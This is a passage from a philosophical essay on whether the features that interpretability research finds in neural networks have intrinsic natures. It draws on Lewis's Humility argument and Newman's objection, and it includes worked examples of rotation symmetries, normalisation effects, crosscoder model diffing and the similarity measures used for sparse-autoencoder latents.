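Other critics question individual steps of Lewis's argument. Leuenberger (2010), in *Humility and Constraints on O-Language*, finds an unstated assumption in it, that our language without its theoretical terms can express only facts about structure. Lewis needs every sentence of this language to keep its truth value if a different property, "schmass", had replaced mass everywhere. Leuenberger sees no reason to believe that, since a language rich enough to describe all our observations might also describe something that changed with the replacement. Schwarz, in *Lewis's argument for Humility*, doubts the second step. "I have a hand" predicts that I have a limb, and "I have something" does not, yet the two sentences have the same logical consequences in a language without the word "hand". A theory and its Ramsey sentence might likewise differ in what they predict even though the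 same observation sentences follow logically from both. Schwarz still finds some force in the simpler idea behind the argument, that we know mass only as whatever plays a certain role.

Whittle accepts that thought but denies that it leaves us ignorant of much. We identify Napoleon by what he did. Another man could conceivably have done the same things, but nobody concludes that historians don't know who Napoleon was. Likewise, if exactly one property plays the mass role, we can identify it as the property that does so. Lewis dismissed this as cheating, and Locke argues that Lewis's stricter standard is one legitimate sense of "identify". But Whittle also points out that Lewis's fundamental properties are simple, with nothing to them except their bare identities and the roles they happen to play, so someone who learned which property plays the mass role would learn very little.

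Esfeld (2009), in *The modal nature of structures in ontic structural realism*, would remove even this small mystery. He sees no reason for a philosophy based on science to accept differences that make no difference to anything else. If a property's effects make it the property it is, then mass and charge cannot trade roles, because anything with the effects of charge would be charge. Schaffer warns that this doesn't refute a sceptic, who only needs the swap to be possible for all we know. But Esfeld's view does remove the metaphysical reason for believing in hidden identities, and an ontic structural realist could make the same argument about features.

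### Known chips

Lewis's argument depends on the final theory being complete. Any instrument we might use to find out which property plays the mass role is part of the world the theory describes, so it can give us only more facts about roles. A memory cell's two states, by contrast, play the X and Y roles in the computation but also have many other effects, so an engineer with a probe can find out whether a given cell stores a 1 as a full capacitor or an empty one.

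Esfeld draws the same contrast for psychology. Different states of the nervous system may play the same psychological role, but scientists can tell them apart by their other effects, whereas Lewis's fundamental properties do not differ in any of their effects. Processors are like states of the nervous system in this respect, because two makes of chip can both run a network perfectly while one uses more power and gives off more heat.

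Even Jackson's story of one property taking over from another has a real and harmless counterpart in computer memory. The charge in a memory capacitor leaks away, so the chip has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second. A weight is therefore stored by different charge now than it was a minute ago, which engineers know because they designed the memory to work this way.

The state of the hardware is therefore intrinsic and knowable, but it can change while the feature stays the same. If someone copies a language model from one company's chips to another's, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has the same direction, fires on the same inputs and has the same effects. When interpretability researchers say they have found a feature in a model, they mean something that survives this kind of copying. A philosopher could consistently hold that copying replaces the old feature with a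 new one that has the same profile, but then two copies of the same model would have no features in common, and even a single copy's feature would be replaced whenever the chip rewrote its memory.

Swapping chips can change a computation slightly, because chips may add numbers in different orders and round at each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, it rounds down to 1.00 after each addition and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01. Such differences can occasionally change a model's next word. They are differences in what the network does with its inputs, so a sufficiently detailed relational profile includes them.

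Humility might still apply at a lower level. Lewis thought that our ignorance of fundamental properties extends to nearly everything made from them, and a chip is made from silicon, electrons and charge. If he is right, nobody fully knows what the charge in a capacitor is, but nobody fully knows what an ordinary object such as a teacup is either. The network also stores its features for the Golden Gate Bridge and income tax in the same kinds of capacitor with the same kind of charge, so the intrinsic nature of charge cannot be what makes one feature different from the other.

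### Coordinates under rotation

The numbers that describe a direction seem more closely tied to a feature than the capacitors are, because they stay the same when the network runs on a different chip. We can test whether they belong to the feature using two directions in a plane, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. If a later part of the network computes the weighted sum x + 2y, it gets 1 from the first direction and 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 from the second.

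Now rotate the plane by about 53 degrees, using the rule

(x, y) → (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y)

The first direction becomes (0.6, 0.8) and the second becomes (−0.28, 0.96). Their cosine is still 0.6 × (−0.28) + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.6. If we apply the same rule to the reader, its weights become (−1, 2). Its output is then −0.6 + 1.6 = 1 for the first direction and 0.28 + 1.92 = 2.2 for the second, the same as before, so the change has no effect on anything later in the network.

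The first feature now has the second feature's old coordinates. This resembles Lewis's exchange of mass and charge, except that we made this exchange ourselves and can see exactly what changed. A direction's coordinates describe how it lies relative to the axes. Like having a brother, they fail the duplication test because they depend on something outside the thing that has them.

A direction may be intrinsic even if its coordinates are not, but its intrinsic properties can't explain why it represents red and another direction represents blue. In a plane that contains one arrow and nothing else, not even axes, a rotation can turn the arrow into any other arrow of the same length, and nothing in the plane shows that it has turned. All single directions are therefore duplicates of one another, and any intrinsic properties one has, the others have too. Someone could still say that each direction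 has a bare identity of its own, like a quiddity. Whittle's comment on quiddities would then apply, since knowing this identity would tell us nothing else about the feature.

### Angles under stretching

The rotation preserved the cosine, but a more general linear transformation can change it. Elhage and colleagues consider such transformations of word embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words. If we apply any invertible linear transformation to the embeddings, and apply its inverse in the weights that act on them, we get an identical model.

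Stretching the first axis by a factor of 2 is such a transformation. It turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) into (1.2, 0.8). The cosine is now

(2 × 1.2) / (2 × √(1.2² + 0.8²)) = 1.2 / 1.442 ≈ 0.83

The two features now look much more similar. But if we halve the reader's first weight, so that its weights are (0.5, 2), it still gets 1 from the first direction and 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 from the second. We could also put the two directions at right angles. The rule (x, y) → (x − 0.75y, 1.25y) sends the original directions to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a reader with weights (1, 2.2) gets the same two numbers.

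If everything that reads a space is linear, the angle between two features is no more fixed than their coordinates. The cosine between two features therefore depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for measuring angles, as well as on the features themselves. This raises the question of which inner product is right.

Some geometrical facts do survive any invertible transformation. In the regular pentagon that Elhage and colleagues' small network learned, each direction is a fixed multiple of the sum of its two neighbours. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are three directions in order around the pentagon, all of length 1, then

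d₁ + d₃ = 2 cos(72°) d₂ ≈ 0.618 d₂

We can stretch the pentagon until it looks nothing like one, and this equation will still hold for the stretched directions. A reader will also get the same thing from each direction, as long as we transform the reader to match the space. Both are relations, so an ontic structural realist would accept them.

### Special axes

The nonlinear parts of real networks take away some of this freedom. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, to each coordinate separately, so (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). If we first rotate (3, −1) by 90 degrees anticlockwise, we get (1, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). The axes matter in such a layer because rotating before ReLU changes the result, and in general no later linear step can undo the change.

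We can rescale a ReLU neuron's activations without changing the network's output. ReLU of 2z is twice ReLU of z, so we can double the neuron's incoming weights and bias if we halve its outgoing weights. Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024), in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough*, treat this as one case of a more general symmetry. They call two networks isomorphic if rescaling each neuron by some non-zero number, and adjusting the weights and activation functions to match, turns one into the other. Isomorphic networks compute the same function, but their hidden activations can be completely different, and every network is isomorphic to infinitely many others. Leblanc and colleagues conclude that any argument based on hidden activations alone is inconsistent.

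Rescaling undermines only some claims about a network's features. "This neuron fires on cats" remains true if we double the neuron's activation. But if one neuron fires at 3 on cats and another fires at 2 on dogs, we can't conclude that the network gives more weight to cats, because rescaling the neurons can reverse that order without changing the network's outputs. Leblanc and colleagues propose replacing hidden activations with a quantity that every isomorphic network shares. For each input, they collapse the whole network into one matrix, in which the entries of each row add up to one output. For a network that classifies handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, this matrix has 10 rows and 784 columns. Rescaling doesn't change the matrix because it relates the input directly to the output, but for the same reason it contains no hidden features to catalogue.

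Rescaling a neuron stretches an axis of activation space, so it changes cosines. In a ReLU layer, the axes are therefore fixed, but the angles between activation directions are partly a matter of convention. How freely neurons can be rescaled depends on the activation function. GPT-2 uses a smoother one called GELU, which turns 1 into about 0.84 and 2 into about 1.95. Doubling the input does not double the output, so the same rescaling would change what the network computes.

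In the residual stream it is the other way round. Before a layer reads the stream, most recent language models apply RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, but we can move these multiplications into the weights of the next step. The denominator depends only on the norm of x, which a rotation preserves, so we can still rotate the stream and counter-rotate its readers and writers. Stretching one axis, however, can now change the result even if we undo the stretch afterwards. The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, and normalising it gives (0.85, 1.13). If we stretch the first axis by 2, normalise and then undo the stretch, we get (0.59, 0.78), which is about 31 per cent shorter. The same procedure leaves the normalised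 value of (0, 4) unchanged. Since the error varies from input to input, no fixed change to the readers can remove it. With normalisation, a researcher can therefore no longer alter angles at will, but the choice of axes is still arbitrary.

GPT-2's version, layer normalisation, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), although it treats all the axes alike. The subtraction is linear, so we can build it into the weights that write to the stream, leaving only RMS normalisation.

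Engineers use the freedom to rotate the residual stream. In trained language models, a few of its coordinates are often far larger than the rest, so storing activations in only four bits causes large errors. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) rotates the stream so that no coordinate is much larger than the others. Before any rounding, the rotated model gives the same outputs as the original.

The large coordinates are still puzzling, because a network that treats all axes alike should not produce unusually large values on only a few of them. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Nelson Elhage, Robert Lasenby and Christopher Olah suspected that the cause was Adam, the algorithm that most developers use to train language models. Adam sets the step size for each weight based on the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. If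 they are right, some axes are special because of how the network was trained, even though the finished network's computation does not depend on that choice.

Two networks with identical outputs could therefore respond differently to further training. To find the difference, a researcher would have to ask what more training with Adam would do, as well as what a feature does in the finished network. The special axes are therefore part of a feature's wider relational profile and are not evidence of an intrinsic nature behind it.

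### The norm

The norm of a latent's direction is a convention, so it can't be part of a feature's nature. For example, a latent with the direction (1.2, 1.6), which has norm 2, adds 3 × (1.2, 1.6) = (3.6, 4.8) to the reconstruction if it fires with strength 3. A latent with the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has norm 1, adds the same vector if it fires with strength 6.

The length of the whole contribution is 6 in both cases, but it affects the computation only through its ratio to the length of the whole activation vector, and a ratio is a relation. RMS normalisation gives the same result for x and for 2x, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. If we doubled the output of everything that writes to the residual stream, the components that read from it would therefore receive almost exactly the same input. A contribution of length 6 in an activation vector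 of length 10 would become one of length 12 in a vector of length 20, which is still 60 per cent of the whole length.

### Comparing norms across two models

In one important case, researchers do learn something from the norms of learned directions. When a company turns a raw language model into a chatbot by further training, researchers want to know which features are new. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to find out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder is like an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. Each latent has a single firing strength for a given text but two directions, one for each model:

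âᴬ(x) = h₁(x)d₁ᴬ + h₂(x)d₂ᴬ + … + bᴬ

âᴮ(x) = h₁(x)d₁ᴮ + h₂(x)d₂ᴮ + … + bᴮ

We can still double a latent's two directions and halve its strength, but this leaves the ratio between their norms as it was. A useful measure is the share of the total norm that belongs to model B:

‖dᴮ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

If the share is about 0.5, the latent contributes equally to both models. If it is close to 1, the latent contributes almost nothing to model A, which suggests that the feature is new in B. When Lindsey and colleagues compared a model before and after further training, most latents had similar norms in both, but smaller groups seemed to belong to only one.

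This information comes from comparing the two models, so it doesn't make the norm intrinsic. Without model A, the norm in model B would again be a convention. The comparison also needs a common scale. Doubling everything in B's residual stream wouldn't change B's behaviour, but it would raise B's share of an evenly split latent's norm from 0.5 to 0.67, so researchers usually rescale the two models' activations to the same average length first.

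A share close to 1 can also be an artefact of training. To keep few latents active, the original crosscoder adds a penalty proportional to each latent's strength times the sum of its two norms. Consider a latent that fires with strength 1 and does not overlap with any others, and suppose that the feature's real contribution to a model has length c. The crosscoder chooses the length ℓ that minimises

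(c − ℓ)² + λℓ

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The best choice is c − λ/2, or zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, a real length of 3 in model B shrinks to 2.5, and a real length of 0.4 in model A shrinks to nothing. The feature then appears to exist only in B, although about 12 per cent of its total length belongs to A.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues (2025) call this artefact "complete shrinkage" and identify a second, "latent decoupling". Suppose a feature has length 1 in both models. One shared latent would incur a penalty of λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate latents, each with a direction in only one model, would incur the same penalty, λ + λ = 2λ. Training therefore does not favour the shared latent, so a feature that both models have may show up as two latents that each seem to belong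 to only one model.

To detect these errors, Minder, Dumas and colleagues take a latent that seems exclusive to the chatbot and measure how much of its direction is present in the original model's activations when the latent fires. They measure this both in the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, which reveals shrinkage, and in the part that other latents reconstructed, which reveals decoupling. In the example above, the unreconstructed part of model A's activation would still extend 0.4 along the latent's direction. When they applied the check to Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found that many of the latents that had seemed new in the chatbot were also present in the original model.

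They also recommend training with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on norms and allows only a fixed number of active latents across a batch of inputs. Small contributions no longer shrink to zero, and a pair of separate latents now takes two of the fixed places where a shared latent would take one. The latents that this method marked as new were much more often really new, and some fire on false information or on different reasons for refusing a request. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried another remedy in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They reserved some latents for the two models to share and penalized these less, so that common features would not take up latents meant for the differences.

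The freedom to rotate limits the check for shrinkage and decoupling. The check tests for the chatbot's direction in the original model, which makes sense because the chatbot started as a copy of that model and most directions have probably changed little. But if someone rotated the original model's residual stream and counter-rotated its weights, the model would behave exactly as before, while the check would test the wrong direction and could classify an old feature as new.

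## What a feature's full relational profile contains

Unless a feature's content turns out to be intrinsic, only its relations distinguish it from other features. There are several kinds of relation, and two features can be close in one and far apart in another. Researchers mostly measure these relations between SAE latents, because each latent has a definite direction and a definite activation strength on every input, whereas nobody has a list of the features a network itself uses.

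### Three kinds of similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define three ways to compare two latents, j and k, whose directions both have length 1. Decoder similarity is the cosine of the angle between the directions dⱼ and dₖ. (The decoder is the part of an SAE that turns strengths back into an activation vector.)

Activation similarity measures how far two latents fire on the same inputs and in the same proportions. If hⱼ(x) is the strength of latent j on input x, and E stands for the average over inputs, it is

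E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²])

Suppose latent j fires with strengths 2, 1 and 0 on three equally common texts, and latent k fires with strengths 1, 2 and 0 on the same texts. Their activation similarity is (2·1 + 1·2 + 0·0) / √(5·5) = 0.8. The similarity is 0 for latents that never fire together and 1 for latents whose strengths are always in the same ratio.

Causal similarity compares what happens to the output when we remove each latent. Let F be the part of the network that comes after the SAE's layer and turns an activation a(x) into an output, such as a language model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token. Removing latent j changes the output by

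eⱼ(x) = F(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) − F(a(x))

and the causal similarity of the two latents is

E[eⱼ·eₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²)

All three numbers describe relations among latents. The firing pattern hⱼ(x) and the effects eⱼ(x) connect a latent to particular texts and tokens, and a similarity leaves those connections out. The activation similarity above would be 0.8 whether the three texts were about bridges or income tax, and a causal similarity doesn't record which tokens became more likely.

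### Directions and firing patterns

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small cases to prove that neither a latent's direction nor its firing pattern determines the other. The SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly in both cases, so reconstruction error can't explain the mismatch.

In one case, every activation is a multiple z of a single direction, say (0.6, 0.8). Two latents share this decoder direction, but one fires when z is at most 2 and the other fires when z is more than 2. The activation (0.6, 0.8), where z is 1, activates only the first latent, and (3, 4), where z is 5, activates only the second. The two latents have a decoder similarity of 1 and an activation similarity of 0.

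In the other case, every activation is a multiple of (1, 1). One latent writes (1, 0), another writes (0, 1), and both always fire with the same strength, so (5, 5) is 5·(1, 0) + 5·(0, 1). Their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

The proof shows what an SAE can contain, but training may not produce it. Training would discourage the pair in the second case, because a single latent with the direction (0.71, 0.71) could replace both. Milder mismatches do occur in trained SAEs. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines two models trained on gene activity in single cells, Geneformer and scGPT. Many latents formed groups that tended to fire together, but their directions showed almost no sign of these groups. The average cosine between directions was 0.0007, and it was barely higher within groups than between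 them. The groups were clear in a map of the latents based on which ones fired together, but not in a map based on their directions.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, deliberately created the opposite mismatch in SAEs for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li copied the SAEs, kept every direction, and shuffled the rules that determine when each latent fires. Li then removed a latent from the original, did the same to the latent with the same direction in the copy, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the change from the original SAE. None of the 640 pairs passed. In another set of copies, Li changed the lengths of the directions and adjusted the strengths to compensate. All 640 pairs then passed, as they should if the norm is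 only a convention.

Li also gives a formula for how differently two latents contribute to the layer where they sit:

1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder similarity, ρ is the activation similarity, and r is the overall strength of the second latent divided by that of the first. The result is the squared difference between their contributions as a fraction of the first contribution's squared size. If r is 1 and both similarities are 0.9, it is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which exceeds the 0.25 that Li allows. So two latents can look very similar by both measures and still make noticeably different contributions.

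### Reading and writing

The direction that a latent writes need not be the direction that it reads, meaning the one onto which the SAE projects an activation to decide how strongly the latent fires. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make the same distinction for a network's own features. Suppose a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. If it read each feature along the direction in which it wrote it, a happy text with no cat in it would give a false reading of 0.6 for "cat". But it could read "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25):

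- "cat" reader on "cat": 1 × 1 − 0.75 × 0 = 1
- "cat" reader on "happy": 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0
- "happy" reader on "cat": 0 × 1 + 1.25 × 0 = 0
- "happy" reader on "happy": 0 × 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.8 = 1

There is no interference, even though the written directions are far from perpendicular. Garg and colleagues conclude that a feature's reading vector must be nearly perpendicular to the directions other features write, but that the written directions can lie close together. They also construct cases in which a feature's own reading and writing vectors are almost perpendicular. For example, the reading vector (1, 10) has a dot product of exactly 1 with the written direction (1, 0), although their cosine is only about 0.1. Such arrangements need long vectors, and Garg and colleagues show that limiting vector length rules out the stranger ones.

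The product of one feature's reading vector with another's written direction is therefore another relation between features. Unlike a cosine, it can be asymmetric, so "cat" may interfere with "happy" even if "happy" doesn't interfere with "cat". It also stays the same when we stretch the space, provided that we adjust the reading vectors to match.

In some SAEs, whether a latent fires also depends directly on other latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the few highest-scoring latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two latents, and three have scores of 5, 4 and 3, the third does not fire, but it would if the second latent's score dropped to 2. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a latent in such an SAE can learn exactly the right direction for a feature and yet almost never fire on it, because other latents score higher. A comparison of directions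 would still count that feature as found.

### Effects when the later network is linear

Activation similarity and the geometry of directions together determine causal similarity in one special case, where the rest of the network is linear apart from a constant: F(a) = Wa + b. Removing latent j then changes the output by

eⱼ(x) = W(a(x) − hⱼ(x)dⱼ) + b − Wa(x) − b = −hⱼ(x)Wdⱼ

The vector Wdⱼ is the latent's direction after the later network has turned it into a change in output. It is the same for every input, so we can take it outside the averages in the definition of causal similarity:

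E[hⱼhₖ](Wdⱼ·Wdₖ) / √(E[hⱼ²]‖Wdⱼ‖² E[hₖ²]‖Wdₖ‖²)

This is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine of the angle between Wdⱼ and Wdₖ.

Suppose the two latents with activation similarity 0.8 have the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model's vocabulary has only three tokens, "bridge", "tower" and "castle". Suppose also that W turns the first direction into (1, 1, 0), which favours "bridge" and "tower", and the second into (0, 1, 1), which favours "tower" and "castle". The cosine of the transformed directions is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5, so the causal similarity is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The definition gives the same value, because over the three texts the products of the effects add up to 4 and the squared sizes of each latent's effects add up to 10, which gives 4/10. The latents' effects therefore overlap even though their decoder similarity is 0.

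The later network can also give similar directions opposite effects. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of about 0.98. If the later network ignores the first coordinate, they change the output by equal and opposite amounts, so their transformed directions have a cosine of −1. With an activation similarity of 0.8, their causal similarity would be −0.8.

It also follows that causal similarity can never be larger in magnitude than activation similarity. The two latents that share a direction but fire on different inputs have a causal similarity of 0, even though each pushes the output the same way whenever it fires. Causal similarity therefore measures whether two latents have the same effect on the same inputs. The cosine of the transformed directions is a better guide to whether they have the same kind of effect when they fire, regardless of which inputs they fire on.

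### Effects that change with the context

The later part of a real language model is nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron applies ReLU to a sum in which our latent contributes 2 and the rest of the text contributes c. If c is 1, removing the latent lowers the neuron's output from 3 to 1. If c is −1, the output falls from 1 to 0, and if c is −3, the output is 0 either way. With thousands of such neurons, removing one latent can change the model's output in different directions and by different amounts, depending on the text.

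Suvorikova and colleagues treat the network as linear around each activation and prove an upper bound on the resulting error in causal similarity. The error is small when the latents' contributions are small, provided the network doesn't curve too sharply anywhere between the original activation and the edited one. Their appendix shows why this condition matters with the function F(z) = z + 10z³. Its linear approximation at zero has slope 1, so a step from 0 to −1 should change the output by −1, but the actual change is −11.

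In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied how much a latent's effects vary across texts, using three SAEs of about 65,000 latents each on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they took up to 64 texts on which it was active and ran the rest of the model twice on each text, once with the latent in the SAE's reconstruction and once without it. The difference in the logits was the latent's effect on that text. Removing a latent always moves the activation along the same line, so any variation in the direction of the effect must arise in the later layers.

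Hoang and colleagues compared "value-like" and "pointer-like" latents. Value-like latents help determine a stored fact, in this case which country a city is in. Pointer-like latents are active in tasks where the answer depends on the prompt, such as copying the word that followed a random sequence earlier in the prompt, or applying a rule about made-up words. If a latent worked like a simple control, its effects would all point in roughly the same direction. To test for this, they required, among other things, an average cosine of at least 0.8 between its effects on different texts.

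Hardly any latents met this standard. Of the 10,632 value-like latents that had measurable effects on enough texts, only 25, about 0.2 per cent, had a consistent direction. About 19 per cent more had effects that varied in a more limited way, for example within a few dimensions. The pointer-like group had 239 members, counting a latent once for each task in which it qualified. Three had a consistent direction, three had effects confined to a few dimensions, and 74 had effects scattered over many. The other 159 fitted none of these patterns, but that doesn't show that their effects were scattered.

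Scattered effects can still matter a great deal. In one of the pointer-like tasks, removing nine latents together cut the model's accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other, similarly active latents left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

These results come from one layer of one model, and the standard of consistency is strict because it covers all the logits. Part of an effect can be stable while the rest varies. For instance, the effects (−1, 2, 0) and (−1, 0, 2) both lower the first token's score by 1, but their cosine is only 0.2. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of partial effect in latents that fire on only one token. Deleting such latents at every layer of six models lowered the score of the latent's own token in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. With the Llama Scope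 family of SAEs, however, the token stayed within a factor of two of its original rank at least 96 per cent of the time. This suggests that the network had the same information elsewhere, and so that a latent's effect depends partly on the rest of the network.

### One profile or many

A latent can have a single profile even if removing it has different effects in different texts, just as a single description of sugar can include that it dissolves in water but not in oil. The latent's effects form one function from texts to changes in output, and a study of 64 texts gives us 64 values of that function.

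This answer is rather trivial, because any list of values counts as a function. The profile would be more unified if a short rule produced the values. Suppose a latent always favours whichever word the model is about to copy. It raises the score of "apple" in one text and "car" in another. These effects have nothing in common when compared token by token, but the effect is the same every time if we describe the output by its role, as "the word to be copied". Hoang and colleagues suggest that something like this explains the scattered effects of pointer-like latents. Their method can't confirm it, since it compares effects token by token. If they are right, how varied a latent's profile looks depends on how we describe outputs. "The word to be copied" is still a relational description, because it identifies a word by its place in the text. It therefore gives the latent no hidden nature.

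We also need a reason to count all the values as belonging to one thing. For an SAE latent, the reason is that the same direction and firing rule apply in every text. We have no such guarantee for a feature of the network itself, and two features that share a direction might be mistaken for one. Their effects would then probably fall into a few tight groups. Hoang and colleagues looked for that pattern and found it in only 12 of the 10,632 value-like latents. They caution that even these groups might reflect different types of prompt rather than different meanings.

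### The choice of inner product

Decoder similarity depends on the choice of inner product, since stretching a space can change its angles without changing what the network computes. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect in small image classifiers by transforming the last hidden layer and adjusting the next weights to match. The cosine between two images' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in a network trained on handwritten digits and 0.05 in one trained on colour photographs. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation. Cain reports a turnover of 28 per cent, but the paper's overlap score of 0.72 is the number of shared neighbours divided by the total number of different neighbours on the two lists, so only one or two of the ten neighbours had changed.

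According to *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), a choice of measure is a hypothesis about which differences in a space carry meaning, and no measure is right for every network. Cain discusses one principled choice, whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in all directions. Suppose the first coordinate varies twice as much as the second and independently of it. Whitening halves the first coordinate, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) become (0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.8), and their cosine drops from 0.6 to 0.35. Applying an invertible transformation beforehand doesn't change whitened cosines, but they do depend on the texts used to measure the variation. On texts where both coordinates varied equally, the cosine would still be 0.6.

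*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a different inner product and tests it on 128 randomly chosen Wikidata items. In several language models, the angles between the items' representations were consistently off 90 degrees under the ordinary inner product but centred close to 90 under the new one. This supports the proposal only if unrelated items should have perpendicular representations. Garg and colleagues show that a network can keep features distinct without making them perpendicular.

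We could instead compare directions by their effects on the logits, using the cosine of Wdⱼ and Wdₖ. Stretching the activation space doesn't affect this cosine, because W changes to compensate. In a nonlinear network, though, W is the best linear approximation, which differs from text to text, so the cosine does too. The cosine also depends on whether we subtract the average from each effect. We may do this because the softmax function, which language models usually use to turn logits into probabilities, gives the same probabilities if we add the same number to every logit. In the example with three tokens, (1, 1, 0) becomes (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) and (0, 1, 1) becomes (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the cosine goes from 0.5 to −0.5. The change is this large because there are only three tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000, subtracting the average would make little difference to an effect on a few tokens.

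### What "full" would have to mean

A full profile has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers usually describe a latent by looking at texts on which it fired, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) points out that these texts don't show where it fails to fire. A latent that seems to detect harmful requests may miss most of them. The paper therefore measures how often a latent fires on new texts that resemble its known examples. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests latents on paraphrases and finds that a latent in a TopK SAE may fail to fire because other latents displace it from the top k. Some latents track the wording itself, so failing to fire on a paraphrase isn't always a fault, but we can only tell by trying different wordings.

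The profile also has to include what would happen if we intervened. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that two things occur together, evidence that changing one changes the other on average, and evidence about what would have happened in a particular case. They checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, and in about half, the wording could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Two latents that have matched in every test so far might likewise respond differently to an untested intervention.

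Counterfactuals are easier to test in a neural network than in most sciences, because we can rerun the same text with one thing changed. But we have to specify what else stays the same. Li removes a latent from the model's real activation, while Hoang and colleagues remove it from the SAE's reconstruction. Suppose a latent contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and the rest of the activation contributes −1, which the SAE fails to reconstruct. Removing the latent lowers the neuron's output from 1 to 0 in the real activation, but from 2 to 0 in the reconstruction. Both are real effects of removing the latent, and a full profile would list them separately.

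Averages also depend on the choice of input distribution, which is how common each kind of text is. If we add a fourth text on which latent j fires with strength 2 and latent k does not fire, their activation similarity falls from 0.8 to 4/√(9 × 5) ≈ 0.60, although neither latent has changed. Suvorikova and colleagues observed a small effect of this kind in a language model trained on children's stories. By a measure based on activation similarity, SAEs from different training runs differed about 2.6 per cent more on stories about family than on stories about animals. They found no clear difference between the two topics in three larger models.

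The choices affect some parts of the profile and not others:

| Relation | What it connects | What we have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | Two latents | An inner product for activations |
| Reading–writing product | Two latents | Neither an inner product nor a distribution |
| Activation similarity | Two latents | An input distribution |
| Causal similarity | Two latents | An input distribution, an inner product for outputs and a way of removing latents |
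| Firing pattern | A latent and inputs | Neither an inner product nor a distribution |
| Effects of removal | A latent, inputs and outputs | A way of removing latents |

How strongly a latent activates on a given text does not depend on how common the text is, and its effect on each token's probability does not depend on how we measure angles. These relations to texts and tokens therefore require neither an input distribution nor an inner product. If we leave them out and describe features only by their relations to one another, most of the remaining relations depend on at least one of these choices, except for the reading–writing products.

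## Newman's objection that claims about structure say too little

A description of features that omits their links to texts and tokens could also omit which relations it is about. It would then specify only that some relation or other connects the features in a certain pattern. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell claimed that physics gives us this kind of knowledge about the world behind our perceptions. Newman replied a year later that such knowledge amounts to almost nothing.

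### Some relation always fits

Newman's argument runs as follows:

1. According to Russell, we know that some relation gives the things in the unobservable world a certain form, W, but we don't know which relation it is.
2. In set theory, a relation between two things is simply a set of ordered pairs. "Is the mother of", for example, is the set of all pairs of a mother and her child.
3. Set theory guarantees that every set of pairs we could form from a collection of things exists, whether or not the pairs have anything in common.
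4. If there are enough things, one of these sets has the form W.
5. Therefore, the claim that some relation gives the things the form W tells us only how many things there are.

The claim that some relation links four latents, A, B, C and D, in a cycle is true whatever the latents do, and it would be true of any other four objects. The four latents make six pairs, and each pair either has a link or doesn't, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of links. Three of these are cycles through all four latents: A–B–C–D–A, A–B–D–C–A and A–C–B–D–A. All 64 sets exist, so there is always a relation that links the latents in a cycle. We can even state a rule for one of the cycles by numbering the latents from 1 to 4 and linking two of them if their numbers differ by 1 or 3.

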